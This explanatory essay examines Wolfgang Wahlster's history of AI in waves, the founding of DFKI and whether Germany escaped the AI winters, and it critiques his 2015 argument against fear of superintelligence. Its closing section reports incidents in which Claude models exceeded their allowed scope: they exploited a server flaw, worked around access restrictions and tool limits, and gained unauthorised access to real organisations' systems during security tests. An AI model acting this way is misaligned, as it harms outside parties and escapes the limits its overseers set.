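# Wolfgang Wahlster's history of AI in waves and the founding of DFKI

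## Who Wahlster is and what the AI winters were

Wolfgang Wahlster, born in Saarbrücken in 1953, is a German computer scientist and one of the founders of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit company owned jointly by firms, universities and research bodies. He led it until 2019. In interviews and essays he describes the history of artificial intelligence (AI) as a series of waves, periods in which one family of methods receives most of the money and attention. He also says the field has been through several hype cycles, in which expectations rise, results disappoint, and funders withdraw. People in the field call a severe withdrawal of funding an AI winter.

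Wahlster uses this history to argue against people who oversell AI and people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He thinks both groups misread how AI develops.

### From Hamburg to Saarbrücken

Wahlster studied computer science, physics and theoretical linguistics at the University of Hamburg from 1972 to 1977, according to his CV, *Lebenslauf des 1. Vizepräsidenten* (2020), from the GDNÄ, the German society of natural scientists and physicians. He dates his first research result, on spoken dialogue systems, to 1975. This is consistent with independent work by historians of West German AI in the Deutsches Museum's *IGGI Ingenieur Geist und Geistes Ingenieure*, who date the Hamburg dialogue project he worked on to 1975 to 1981. The historians also report that West German funders began to favour applied research in the mid-1970s, and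 that language researchers followed, moving from linguistics towards machines that people could talk to.

The Hamburg program, HAM-RPM, conversed in colloquial German about small, interchangeable scenes, as v. Hahn, Hoeppner and colleagues explain in *The Anatomy of the Natural Language Dialogue System HAM-RPM*. One scene was a living room, and another was a street with cars and trees. Wahlster's 1981 doctorate dealt with the narrower problem of how such a program can explain its uncertain conclusions to the person it is talking to.

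Wahlster moved to Saarland University in 1982 as an associate professor. DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae Wahlster* dates his full professorship and chair of AI to 1984, though shorter biographies date the chair to 1982. He headed the German AI association from 1986 to 1988 and became a scientific director of DFKI when it opened in 1988. He later became its chief executive, in 1996 according to his DFKI profile page, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. mult. Wolfgang Wahlster*, or in 1997 according to Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025). Both sources end his term in 2019, and he has advised DFKI since. His best-known project there, Verbmobil, ran from 1993 to 2000 and aimed to translate speech directly into speech.

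### A rule and a set of weights

Wahlster sorts AI methods into two families. Symbolic methods work with explicit facts, rules and logic. The methods he calls numerical, which include neural networks, are based on statistics and calculus.

HAM-RPM offers a small example of symbolic AI. In *Glancing, Referring and Explaining in the Dialogue System HAM-RPM* (1978), Wahlster, Jameson and Hoeppner imagine someone asking the program whether a parking zone is tarred when the zone is out of sight, so the program has to rely on general knowledge. It has two rules and three facts: a parking zone is part of a street, a street is a thoroughfare, and thoroughfares are usually tarred. The first rule gives a thing the properties of the kind it belongs to, so the street is tarred. The second gives a thing the properties of the whole it is part of, so the parking zone is probably tarred too.

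The programmers gave each rule a number for its uncertainty, 0.5 for the step from kind to member and 0.8 for the step from whole to part. The program records each step as it takes it. If the person asks for an explanation, the program lists the steps with the least certain first and leaves out trivial ones.

The price is that people have to write all this knowledge down. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Hybride KI* lists the cost of hand-coding among the drawbacks of symbolic AI, together with the difficulty of representing knowledge that people have but cannot spell out. (Wahlster has sat on that expert platform's steering committee since 2017.)

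Reading handwritten digits is a good case for the other family, because hardly anyone can state what makes a scrawl a seven. In *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes how Bell Labs approached the problem from the mid-1980s. The engineers trained a neural network on examples rather than writing rules about loops and strokes. The digits came from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image and produces a guess, which a training procedure compares with the correct label. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986, then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The procedure replaces each weight *w* with *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where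 *E* is the error and η is a small step size. After enough examples, the guesses become good. In 1996 NCR, a maker of business machines, built the technology into its commercial check readers.

The network has no equivalent of HAM-RPM's record of steps. Haigh points out that its weights don't correspond in any documented way to particular pieces of knowledge. Wahlster's later case for hybrid AI, which combines the two families, starts from the fact that each is strong where the other is weak.

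### The promises of 1956 and the cuts of the 1970s

The usual history begins in the summer of 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy organised a workshop at Dartmouth College. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, the participants were convinced that one could describe every aspect of human intelligence precisely enough for a computer to simulate it. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation.

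Most of the money came from the US military. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supported well-connected groups, especially at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a demand for particular results, as Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. This suited the researchers, but a change of mind in one or two offices could end it. Machine translation was the first field to lose its American funding, after a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA judged its progress harshly in 1966.

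In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and wrote his survey in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains the survey and comments from other scientists.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. He thought two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system, had each produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for. The third, which he called building robots, covered programs and machines that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks or using language, without doing a useful job. He found the results there almost entirely discouraging, and because only this category connected the other two, he doubted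 that AI was a single field.

Lighthill's general diagnosis was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at every step faces a hundred possible two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so a method that works well on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. Faster computers help very little against such growth. Lighthill observed that programs escaped it only when their programmers built in a large amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. His favourite example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from measurements. Meanwhile, respected scientists were still writing to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

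The historian Jon Agar re-examined Lighthill's independence in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) draws on Agar's work in noting that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. This doesn't make Lighthill's criticisms wrong, but it does make his report poor evidence that a neutral judge found AI wanting.

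In his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three boxes left no room for AI's main subject, the study of problem solving in its own right, and that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He conceded that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions with dates attached, and that "regrettably they were mistaken".

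In Britain the academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, AI laboratories lost easy funding partly because of a law that had nothing to do with whether AI worked. After Vietnam, Congress worried about military power over the universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. Broken promises alone therefore don't explain the AI winter.

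Haigh doubts that the 1970s should be called an AI winter. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, and found that they grew from 1,241 when the Lighthill report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the darkest years. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and a laboratory can lose its grant while more students take up the subject. Haigh acknowledges this, but argues that the field grew even though a few famous laboratories suffered.

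### The expert-system boom and its collapse

AI businesses in the 1980s built expert systems around the kind of built-in knowledge Lighthill had remarked on. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from rules written with human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, its chief promoter, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. His group's Mycin system diagnosed blood infections. To build such a system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, ran the rules on test cases, and traced each mistake back to the rule responsible.

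The showpiece was XCON, which turned customer orders at the computer maker DEC into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh describes this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM. Governments also invested, largely out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project promised computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. In 1983 the American military agency, by then renamed DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

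The phrase "AI winter" dates from the middle of this boom. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described to a meeting of the American AI association what might happen within five years, a scenario in which the vehicles failed to drive, Japan gave up, every startup folded, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some colleagues were calling this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. People only later applied the term to the 1970s as well.

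Much of his scenario came true. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to high-performance numerical work, and Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure. Japan also cut its research budgets, as Stöckle notes in the 2019 German essay *Künstliche Intelligenz, gefangen im Hypezyklus*. Investors stopped backing startups. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low in about 1999.

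Haigh argues that expert systems lost their market because of upkeep. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it; by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the failure to special hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. bidt attributes it to the fact that specialists cannot put much of their knowledge into words. These explanations are broadly compatible, but expensive hardware is a temporary commercial problem, while knowledge that nobody can write down is a limit of the symbolic method.

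Haigh compares AI with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea of disputed practicality and reached the market through startups with university ties. Relational databases became standard in business, which suggests that high expectations do not doom a technology. Success depended on whether ordinary companies could run the product.

He also warns that his account may fit only the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Germany may be another exception, since DFKI was founded in 1988, just as the American market was collapsing.

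### Numerical methods take over

While AI was out of fashion, numerical methods advanced, often under other names. An IBM group had worked on speech recognition since the 1970s by training statistical models on large collections of text. One of its best sources was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defense against antitrust suits. By about 1992, statistical models had replaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research. Neural networks took longer to catch on. A few groups, including Hinton's in Toronto, kept developing them outside the mainstream until the 2010s, when deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in AI. Language models, networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then brought AI to the general public.

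In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls disappointment the main theme of AI's history up to the early 2000s, apart from the brief expert-system industry. Disappointment has not been the main theme of the years since.

### A participant as historian

Few people are better placed than Wahlster to know what German AI researchers promised, and to whom. He was doing research before the expert-system boom, headed the German AI association at the height of the boom, and ran a research institute through the long slump that followed. He has supervised 77 doctoral dissertations, and he advised the German government on information technology from 2006 to 2014.

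Insiders also have blind spots. Haigh traces the legend of a general AI winter in the 1970s to the elite laboratories, whose researchers felt the cuts most and were also the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs. Wahlster holds a similar position in Germany, and he also has an institution to look after. An account in which AI moves in waves and patience is rewarded makes DFKI look far-sighted. Writers further from the events make mistakes too. Stöckle wrongly says that Parliament commissioned the Lighthill report, and bidt dates the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov to 1994.

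In the Saarland Informatics Campus' *Wolfgang Wahlster receives the Konrad Zuse Medal*, Wahlster responds to receiving the German Informatics Society's highest award. He recalls his 1975 result on spoken dialogue systems, "systems that today are widely known through ChatGPT", and mentions years of scepticism from colleagues and "some setbacks". The date is sound, but the connection to ChatGPT is much weaker. Both ChatGPT and HAM-RPM, the Hamburg program, hold conversations, but HAM-RPM relied on handwritten facts and rules, while ChatGPT relies on weights produced by training.

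## The founding of DFKI in 1988 and whether Germany escaped the AI winters

Wahlster gave a more positive account of German AI in a 2015 interview with the trade weekly Computerwoche, ten years before he spoke of "some setbacks". He said that German researchers had always done well by sticking to the facts, doing serious basic research and putting sensible applications into practice with industry, and that this was why Germany had avoided the AI winters of the United States.

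DFKI, which opened in 1988 to bring research and industry together, is a good test of this claim.

### The ministry's plan

Accounts differ on who started DFKI. The German Informatics Society credits Wahlster with an initiative in about 1986. Sociologists and historians give more credit to the federal research ministry. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023) write in *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz*, a sociological study of AI's ups and downs in West Germany, that the ministry prompted the founding. The historian Jakob Tschandl's more detailed account, in Seising's collection *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), centers on the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, and Steffen Isensee, the official responsible for AI. Both versions may be true, since the ministry consulted AI researchers and Wahlster headed their association from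 1986.

The ministry already had a large computing laboratory, the Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung (GMD) near Bonn, and paid 90% of its basic funding. It had come to regret such arrangements because most scientists at the big state laboratories had permanent contracts. When a research topic went out of date, the ministry went on paying people it could not easily move to other work. In October 1985 a commission under the physicist Hans-Joachim Queisser recommended that researchers spend three to ten years on a topic. It also wanted them to be free to join companies or start their own.

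The ministry first tried out its new policy in AI. Isensee announced an AI centre in 1986 and explained the terms to researchers that August. The scientists would choose their own topics, but the ministry would design the selection procedure. Industry and the ministry would fund the centre jointly, and after 10 to 15 years the ministry would give up its financial and legal responsibility. Isensee called this a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for the point where a part is designed to break.

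The researchers liked the idea of bringing AI's branches together in one place, but they wanted secure jobs and worried that the centre would drain the universities. They thought a staff of more than 20 scientists was unrealistic because West Germany had too few qualified people, so they asked for the centre to grow in stages. They also objected to the proposed topics, saying that expert systems were not really central to AI and that computer vision, robotics and knowledge representation were missing. Tschandl suggests that this objection may have been partly a tactic to stop the centre from becoming too applied.

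The worry about numbers did not last. By about 2020, DFKI had 640 researchers from 65 countries working on more than 250 projects (Teich, 2020, *Meilensteine der Entwicklung Künstlicher Intelligenz*).

### Two towns and eleven shareholders

DFKI opened in both Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, which lie in different federal states. The universities in both cities already had AI professors, Jörg Siekmann in Kaiserslautern and Wahlster in Saarbrücken, and both used GMD software in some of their projects. The choice of location caused a political dispute, and several other states set up their own AI centres. Bavaria founded one called FORWISS, another opened in Ulm, and North Rhine-Westphalia followed with a research network and Hamburg with a laboratory.

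Siekmann and Wahlster also have competing claims to be Germany's first AI professor. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski name Siekmann, whom Kaiserslautern appointed in 1983. Wahlster's claim depends on whether he received his chair in 1982 or in 1984, the date in DFKI's CV of him. If the later date is right, he became a professor before Siekmann but received a chair after him.

The note printed beside the Computerwoche interview simplifies Wahlster's career in a similar way. It lists him as DFKI's chief executive since 1988, but he took that post only in 1996 or 1997.

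DFKI is a company, and by 1990 it had eleven shareholders, including Siemens, the software house ADV/Orga and the GMD. A share gave its holder a say in the direction of research and early knowledge of the results, as Isensee described in the GMD's case.

Much of the public money for AI came through joint projects, in which companies and research institutes shared the work and the cost. The ministry had made such projects a condition of its AI funding in the mid-1980s. If a company led the project, industry paid half. If a university or institute led it and the work was mostly basic research, the ministry paid 75% and the industrial partners 25%. The more applied the work, the more industry paid, up to half.

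The scheme gave companies a reason to take results seriously, but Thomas Christaller, who led the GMD's expert-system group, complained that it favoured work from which the industrial partners expected a profit, which nobody could estimate for basic research. Riesenhuber wanted funding to stay tight. In a speech at the GMD in 1988, he said that support should help companies over a threshold that looked too high to them, without letting anyone become complacent. He also said that anyone founding an institute should already be thinking about its possible end.

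That end has not come. The research ministry was still paying for projects at DFKI in 2015, 27 years after the founding, including one on teams of workers and robots. By then the centre had added sites in Bremen and Berlin.

DFKI's first research goal was an "intelligent specialist", a program with everyday intelligence as well as expert knowledge. The GMD was working on a similar idea, an "assistant computer". The two institutions had almost the same job of doing research that was too applied for a university and too early for a product. In public, both sides spoke of cooperation. Isensee's example was a planned joint project with four partners, including the GMD and DFKI. When Christaller summed up the GMD's part of that work in 1994, he did not mention DFKI.

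### What DFKI owed to the expert-system boom

The funding that helped make DFKI possible went mostly to expert systems. In March 1984, with Japan's Fifth Generation project under way, the federal government planned to spend about 200 million marks by 1988 on knowledge processing and pattern recognition. Officials argued that a country dependent on exports must not fall behind. They concentrated on expert systems because they expected these to be the first to show that AI was useful in practice.

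The ministry wanted quick proof because, according to its 1988 report, it had set out to prevent a widely feared "KI-Winter". It planned to do this by investing in the technology whose failure would bring the next winter.

Seven projects on knowledge-based systems received 77.3 million marks in total, of which 44.7 million went to the five that dealt with expert systems. The best-known project extended BABYLON, a program the GMD group had already begun, and adapted it to more kinds of computer. BABYLON was a shell, a program that contains the machinery for drawing conclusions but no specialist knowledge, so a company can fill it with rules about gearboxes or credit risks. Shells appealed to the ministry because researchers would build the difficult general part and companies would add the rest.

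The ministry needed little evidence to declare in 1988 that AI had proved its practical value, and it named no system that had done so. An early trial at GMD had left the question open. A GMD group worked with Ford in Cologne to build a system that diagnosed faults in one type of automatic transmission. The system began with general questions, picked out a likely fault, and then asked more specific questions to check it. The specialist who had helped build it judged its questions and diagnoses correct. But Jürgen Walther, who described the project in 1985, admitted that nobody yet knew whether the system would work outside the laboratory, or whether a layperson could use it to diagnose faults like an expert.

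Christaller believed that the joint projects did much to create the new AI centres, because most of the companies backing the centres had taken part in the projects. Three partners from the BABYLON project became DFKI shareholders: the GMD, Siemens and ADV/Orga. DFKI was in this sense a product of the boom, but it also resulted from the ministry's impatience with permanent laboratories, which dated from the budget troubles of the 1970s and had little to do with AI. The researchers who negotiated over the centre wanted it to go well beyond expert systems.

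The boom years do not fit Wahlster's picture of a sober German field very well. Walther wrote that the coming generation of computers would free computing from the "burden of programming", since users would simply enter what they knew and the machine would find the solution. Elsewhere in the same article he was more careful and called extracting knowledge from experts the main bottleneck. American promoters in the 1980s mixed ambition and caution in much the same way.

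### The downturn of the early 1990s

Wahlster is right that Germany escaped the AI winter of the 1970s. The experts whom Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski interviewed agreed that the harsh criticism of AI in the United States and Britain hardly affected West Germany. This was mainly because West Germany had started late and had very little AI research to cut. Its AI researchers held their first organised meeting in Bonn in February 1975, with about 30 people.

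It is less clear that Germany escaped the second winter. By 1990 BABYLON had about 60 installations, mostly in research and development departments. The group's first leader had left the GMD in 1987 to sell it through his own company, failed, and returned. A Volkswagen subsidiary then tried to sell it and also failed. BABYLON was written in LISP, which AI researchers liked but ordinary companies hardly used, and for a long time it ran only on special machines. Christaller suspected that the program never fitted in with the software its customers already had.

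Christaller also used a survey from about 1990 to judge how satisfied companies were with expert systems in general. The journal *KI* had sent questionnaires to 58 large German companies, and 13 replied. They gave their systems an average grade of 2.5 on the German school scale, where 1 is the best and 6 the worst. Thirteen replies are weak evidence, and companies that had given up on expert systems had little reason to answer. Christaller still thought the grade should worry his colleagues.

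Seising and Piel (2024), in *IGGI*, the final report of the Deutsches Museum's project on West German AI, write that both state and industry reduced their investments in AI once it became clear in the early 1990s that Japan would miss its goals and that commercially successful expert systems would remain the exception. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski write that companies cut their AI research dramatically. Industry's contributions to the AI institutes fell so far that the institutes' survival was in doubt, and reports from the time describe a temporary collapse of the job market for computer scientists. DFKI's funding also shrank, and the number of companies among its shareholders fell clearly during the 1990s.

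Tschandl concludes that the winter the ministry had feared arrived in 1992 and 1993. It also fits Wahlster's 2015 description of high expectations, disappointment and deep cuts, at least in industry.

The AI boom of the 1980s collapsed later in Germany than in the United States. DARPA was already moving its money elsewhere at the end of 1987, while Isensee was still praising BABYLON as a future product in 1990. One likely reason is that the German joint projects had started late and ran until 1989, so public funding continued after American investors had left. DFKI was founded during this delay, in 1988, so its founding does not make Germany an exception to the collapse.

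The cuts had other causes besides disappointment with AI. Riesenhuber blamed tight research budgets in 1991 on the cost of reunification. Companies had also lost money on other ambitious schemes, such as fully computerised factories, and the whole information technology sector went into recession in 1992.

It is harder to say how deep the public cuts went. Of the 200 million marks announced in 1984, the ministry had paid out 151 million by 1990, but that shortfall arose during the boom and doesn't show what happened to funding afterwards. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski describe the period after the crisis as a long consolidation, in which research continued with fewer promises and a wider range of topics, and they do not regard the 1990s in Germany as simply a winter. Siekmann wrote in 1994 that the boom had left behind a research structure unmatched elsewhere in Europe. That same year, the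 consultancy Arthur D. Little evaluated ten years of federal AI funding. It rated the building of research capacity above average, the transfer of results into practice below average, and their commercial use unsatisfactory.

The winter was also milder in some places than in others. In 1991 Bernd Reuse took charge of AI funding at the ministry. Christaller recalled that Reuse wanted to concentrate all federally funded AI research at DFKI and close the GMD's group, and that the ministry stopped approving the group's proposals. The group turned to companies and European funds, and broke up in about 1998. By 2001 the GMD itself had merged into the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research. Christaller was on the losing side, and this account comes from an interview with him. If he is right, DFKI had a protector in the ministry during the worst years, and its leaders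 felt less of the winter than their competitors did.

### Did industry protect German AI?

The evidence fits Wahlster's claim about the outcome better than his explanation for it. He credits work with industry for preventing the winters, but industry withdrew heavily. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, academic researchers mainly drove the consolidation of the 1990s, with some public money and only occasional help from companies.

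One finding does support Wahlster. German companies were slow to buy expert systems in the 1980s because they found them complicated, expensive to introduce and of uncertain benefit. The market never grew very large, so it could not shrink as much. But this was due to customers' caution, while Wahlster credits researchers.

The historians who found these cuts had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The federal research ministry paid for the Deutsches Museum project, Wahlster supported the application for it, and he and other DFKI directors advised the team. Any influence from these ties would more likely have made the account kinder.

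Wahlster's remarks on receiving the Zuse Medal in 2025 are closer to the record. Tschandl confirms that colleagues were sceptical. In the early 1980s influential German computer scientists rejected AI, some because they came from a mathematical tradition and others because they objected on moral or philosophical grounds to the idea that a machine could think. The GMD took up AI only after the economist Norbert Szyperski became its head in 1981 and toured American laboratories to find out what was new.

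"Some setbacks" understates the decade after the boom. One computer scientist told Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski that until around 2000 AI was essentially an academic discipline, with modest successes that people often smiled at.

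## The 2015 interview: past hype as an argument against fear of superintelligence

Wahlster's remark that Germany escaped the AI winters was an aside in a 2015 interview about the dangers of AI. Prominent entrepreneurs and scientists were warning about AI at the time, and Jan-Bernd Meyer, an editor at Computerwoche, asked him whether it endangers people. Wahlster replied that more than 30 years in the field had given him more and more respect for human intelligence. AI had beaten a world chess champion, translated conversations on smartphones and driven cars, but he called it science fiction to claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity.

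He gave his reasons piecemeal, as people do in interviews. Put in order, they look like this:

1. AI has been through inflated booms before, over neural networks and later over expert systems, and a new bubble is forming around machine learning.
2. The people who inflate expectations are often popular writers with no scientific standing among AI researchers.
3. Machine learning differs in principle from human learning, and machines can acquire common sense only to a very limited extent.
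4. In everyday tasks, AI doesn't even reach preschool level.
5. AI researchers want to assist people, and have no wish to copy them perfectly.
6. Therefore an AI that threatens humanity is science fiction.

The argument has a historical part, about hype and the people who spread it, and a technical part, about what machines lack. The point about researchers' aims supports the argument least, because people who fear superintelligence worry that a system will do things its makers never intended.

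The historical half of the argument supports the conclusion only if a field that has disappointed before will keep disappointing, and the technical half only if a machine must learn or think like a person to be dangerous.

### Kurzweil as the opponent

Meyer brought up Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence within decades. Meyer called him a sceptic, although Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence. Wahlster regretted that Kurzweil found so many listeners. He said that well-known American computer scientists had distanced themselves from Kurzweil's extreme ideas, which ranged from superintelligence to immortality. He saw public fear as a reaction to these ideas, and thought that researchers should take it very seriously even though the claims behind it were wrong.

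Kurzweil is a convenient opponent, but someone can reject immortality and every date he has proposed and still worry about AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a November 2015 discussion paper for a German-language effective altruism foundation (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015), argued that risks on this scale deserve very serious attention even if their probability is low. To answer that argument, Wahlster would have to show that the probability is close to zero, which he can't do with a list of old exaggerations.

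### The risks he accepted

Wahlster did see risks in AI. He wanted researchers to work hard on the reliability and security of systems that control critical equipment. He worried especially about cyberattacks on AI, because the software is so complex that people may not immediately notice when it behaves strangely. He also pointed out that large programs almost always contain errors, and that terrorists and financial criminals could misuse the technology. His partial remedy for programming errors came from symbolic AI, which has programs that prove logically that software is free of certain mistakes. These worked at least for small safety-critical modules.

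His main demand was that learning systems explain their proposals. He imagined the control room of a nuclear power station, where an automated system reports an incident and recommends an emergency shutdown. The operator must be able to ask why. Wahlster said an operator who doesn't understand the explanation at all shouldn't carry out the proposal. He said much the same about a doctor to whom IBM's Watson system recommends a dangerous operation. The doctor is liable for the result, so the system has to convince him as a colleague would.

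The rule suits the operation better than the reactor. Operating is the risky choice, so a doctor who doesn't understand the advice is right to wait. In a reactor, shutting down is usually the cautious choice. An unnecessary shutdown costs money, but an operator who refuses a necessary one because the explanation confused him may cause an accident.

Wahlster also set a fairly low standard for explanations. He conceded that nobody can follow in detail how a complex system learns from terabytes of data, and asked for explanations that at least make the results plausible. But a plausible explanation of a neural network's output may have little to do with how the network computed it. Wahlster's old Hamburg program, HAM-RPM, met a higher standard because it listed its actual steps.

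In *Erklärbare KI*, a conversation with Rolf Drechsler, who heads a research department at DFKI, Wenke (2026) writes that people can still hardly trace how neural networks reach their decisions. Anyone who followed Wahlster's rule strictly would have to ignore much of the advice that AI now gives.

### Whether old disappointments limit new machines

A run of failed predictions is a fair reason to distrust the next prediction of the same kind, but it does not limit what machines can do. Of Wahlster's examples, only expert systems clearly fit his argument. Neural networks disappointed their early promoters, but today's language models are built on them. Machine learning, the third item on his list, is the broader field that includes neural networks.

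German computer scientists still appeal to the pattern. Andreas Polze, a professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, did so in Walsroder Zeitung's *Potsdamer HPI-Professor ist sich sicher* (2026). He said he was living through his third AI summer, after language processing in the 1970s and rule-based systems around 1985, and that a winter had followed each of the earlier two. According to the headline, he is certain that AI will not take over the world.

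Polze's list of booms differs from Wahlster's, and each includes only two that have ended, which is a very small sample. Polze is also more cautious than Wahlster about what to conclude from past booms. He uses "winter" to mean, first of all, that development continues quite differently from what people expected. He doesn't know what will come of the present summer, and rejects only the hope that AI will solve all problems once and for all.

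In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
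|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

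The last row counts most against Wahlster's picture. The researchers had published at the leading conferences, so they had the standing he asked for, yet their forecast seems to have been off by almost three decades. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

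Todd's scores show that AI doesn't always fall short of expectations, and that people who heavily discounted the promises made the larger mistake. But the scores cover only 18 months, whereas forecasts were too optimistic for several decades. Todd also has a stake in the result because critics accused him of hype in 2025, although he marks down his own forecasts. Test scores and revenue provide little evidence about whether AI could escape control. Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

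Wahlster could point to a smaller collection, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By mid-August 2026, the site had settled five of its twelve forecasts and marked four of those five as missed. For example, Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton had expected it to make radiologists obsolete. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

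Five forecasts are too few to prove much, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Still, its results are compatible with Todd's finding that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. A famous person who names an early date will often be wrong even when most experts underestimate progress.

### Whether danger requires a human-like mind

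Parts of the technical half of the argument have held up better than others. Machines still learn differently from people, as the computer scientist Barbara Hammer explains in Welt der Physik's *KI lernt anders als Menschen* (2026), but what they can do has changed a great deal since 2015.

At a press briefing in December 2023, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt joked that ChatGPT had just turned one and still couldn't blow out a birthday candle. He said it lacked touch and a feel for grasping things, and he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, was a long way off. Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University, also on the panel, said ChatGPT could reason logically only to a very limited extent. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved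 hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so Hoos's point no longer describes current systems. Those results don't answer Kersting's point, and he had already remarked that people once treated chess as the test of machine intelligence and were now doing the same with mathematics.

Wahlster had noticed this unevenness in 2015. He said the best backgammon programs could beat the best players, but no AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He found the gap reassuring, but it shouldn't be, because a system only needs the abilities that a particular kind of harm requires. A system that is good enough with computers can break into them even if it can't teach a child to ride a bicycle.

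Hoos shared much of Wahlster's low opinion of the machines but came to a very different practical conclusion. He agreed that AGI was still far away but wanted to ban research aimed at it, because he thought society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly. He also thought part of the danger was already present, because people credit AI systems with abilities they don't have.

Events at the American AI company Anthropic provide more direct evidence. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that nobody had intended its model Claude to take. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of one of its tools. Anthropic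 judged the real-world effects minimal.

Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

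The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had a similar problem in a trial that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by August partly to the company's own poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

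A narrow task and the means to pursue it were enough for all of this, without human-like learning or a desire for independence. The lack of common sense, which Wahlster saw as a reason for calm, may even have made matters worse, since a sensible person would probably have stopped to check whether the systems were real.

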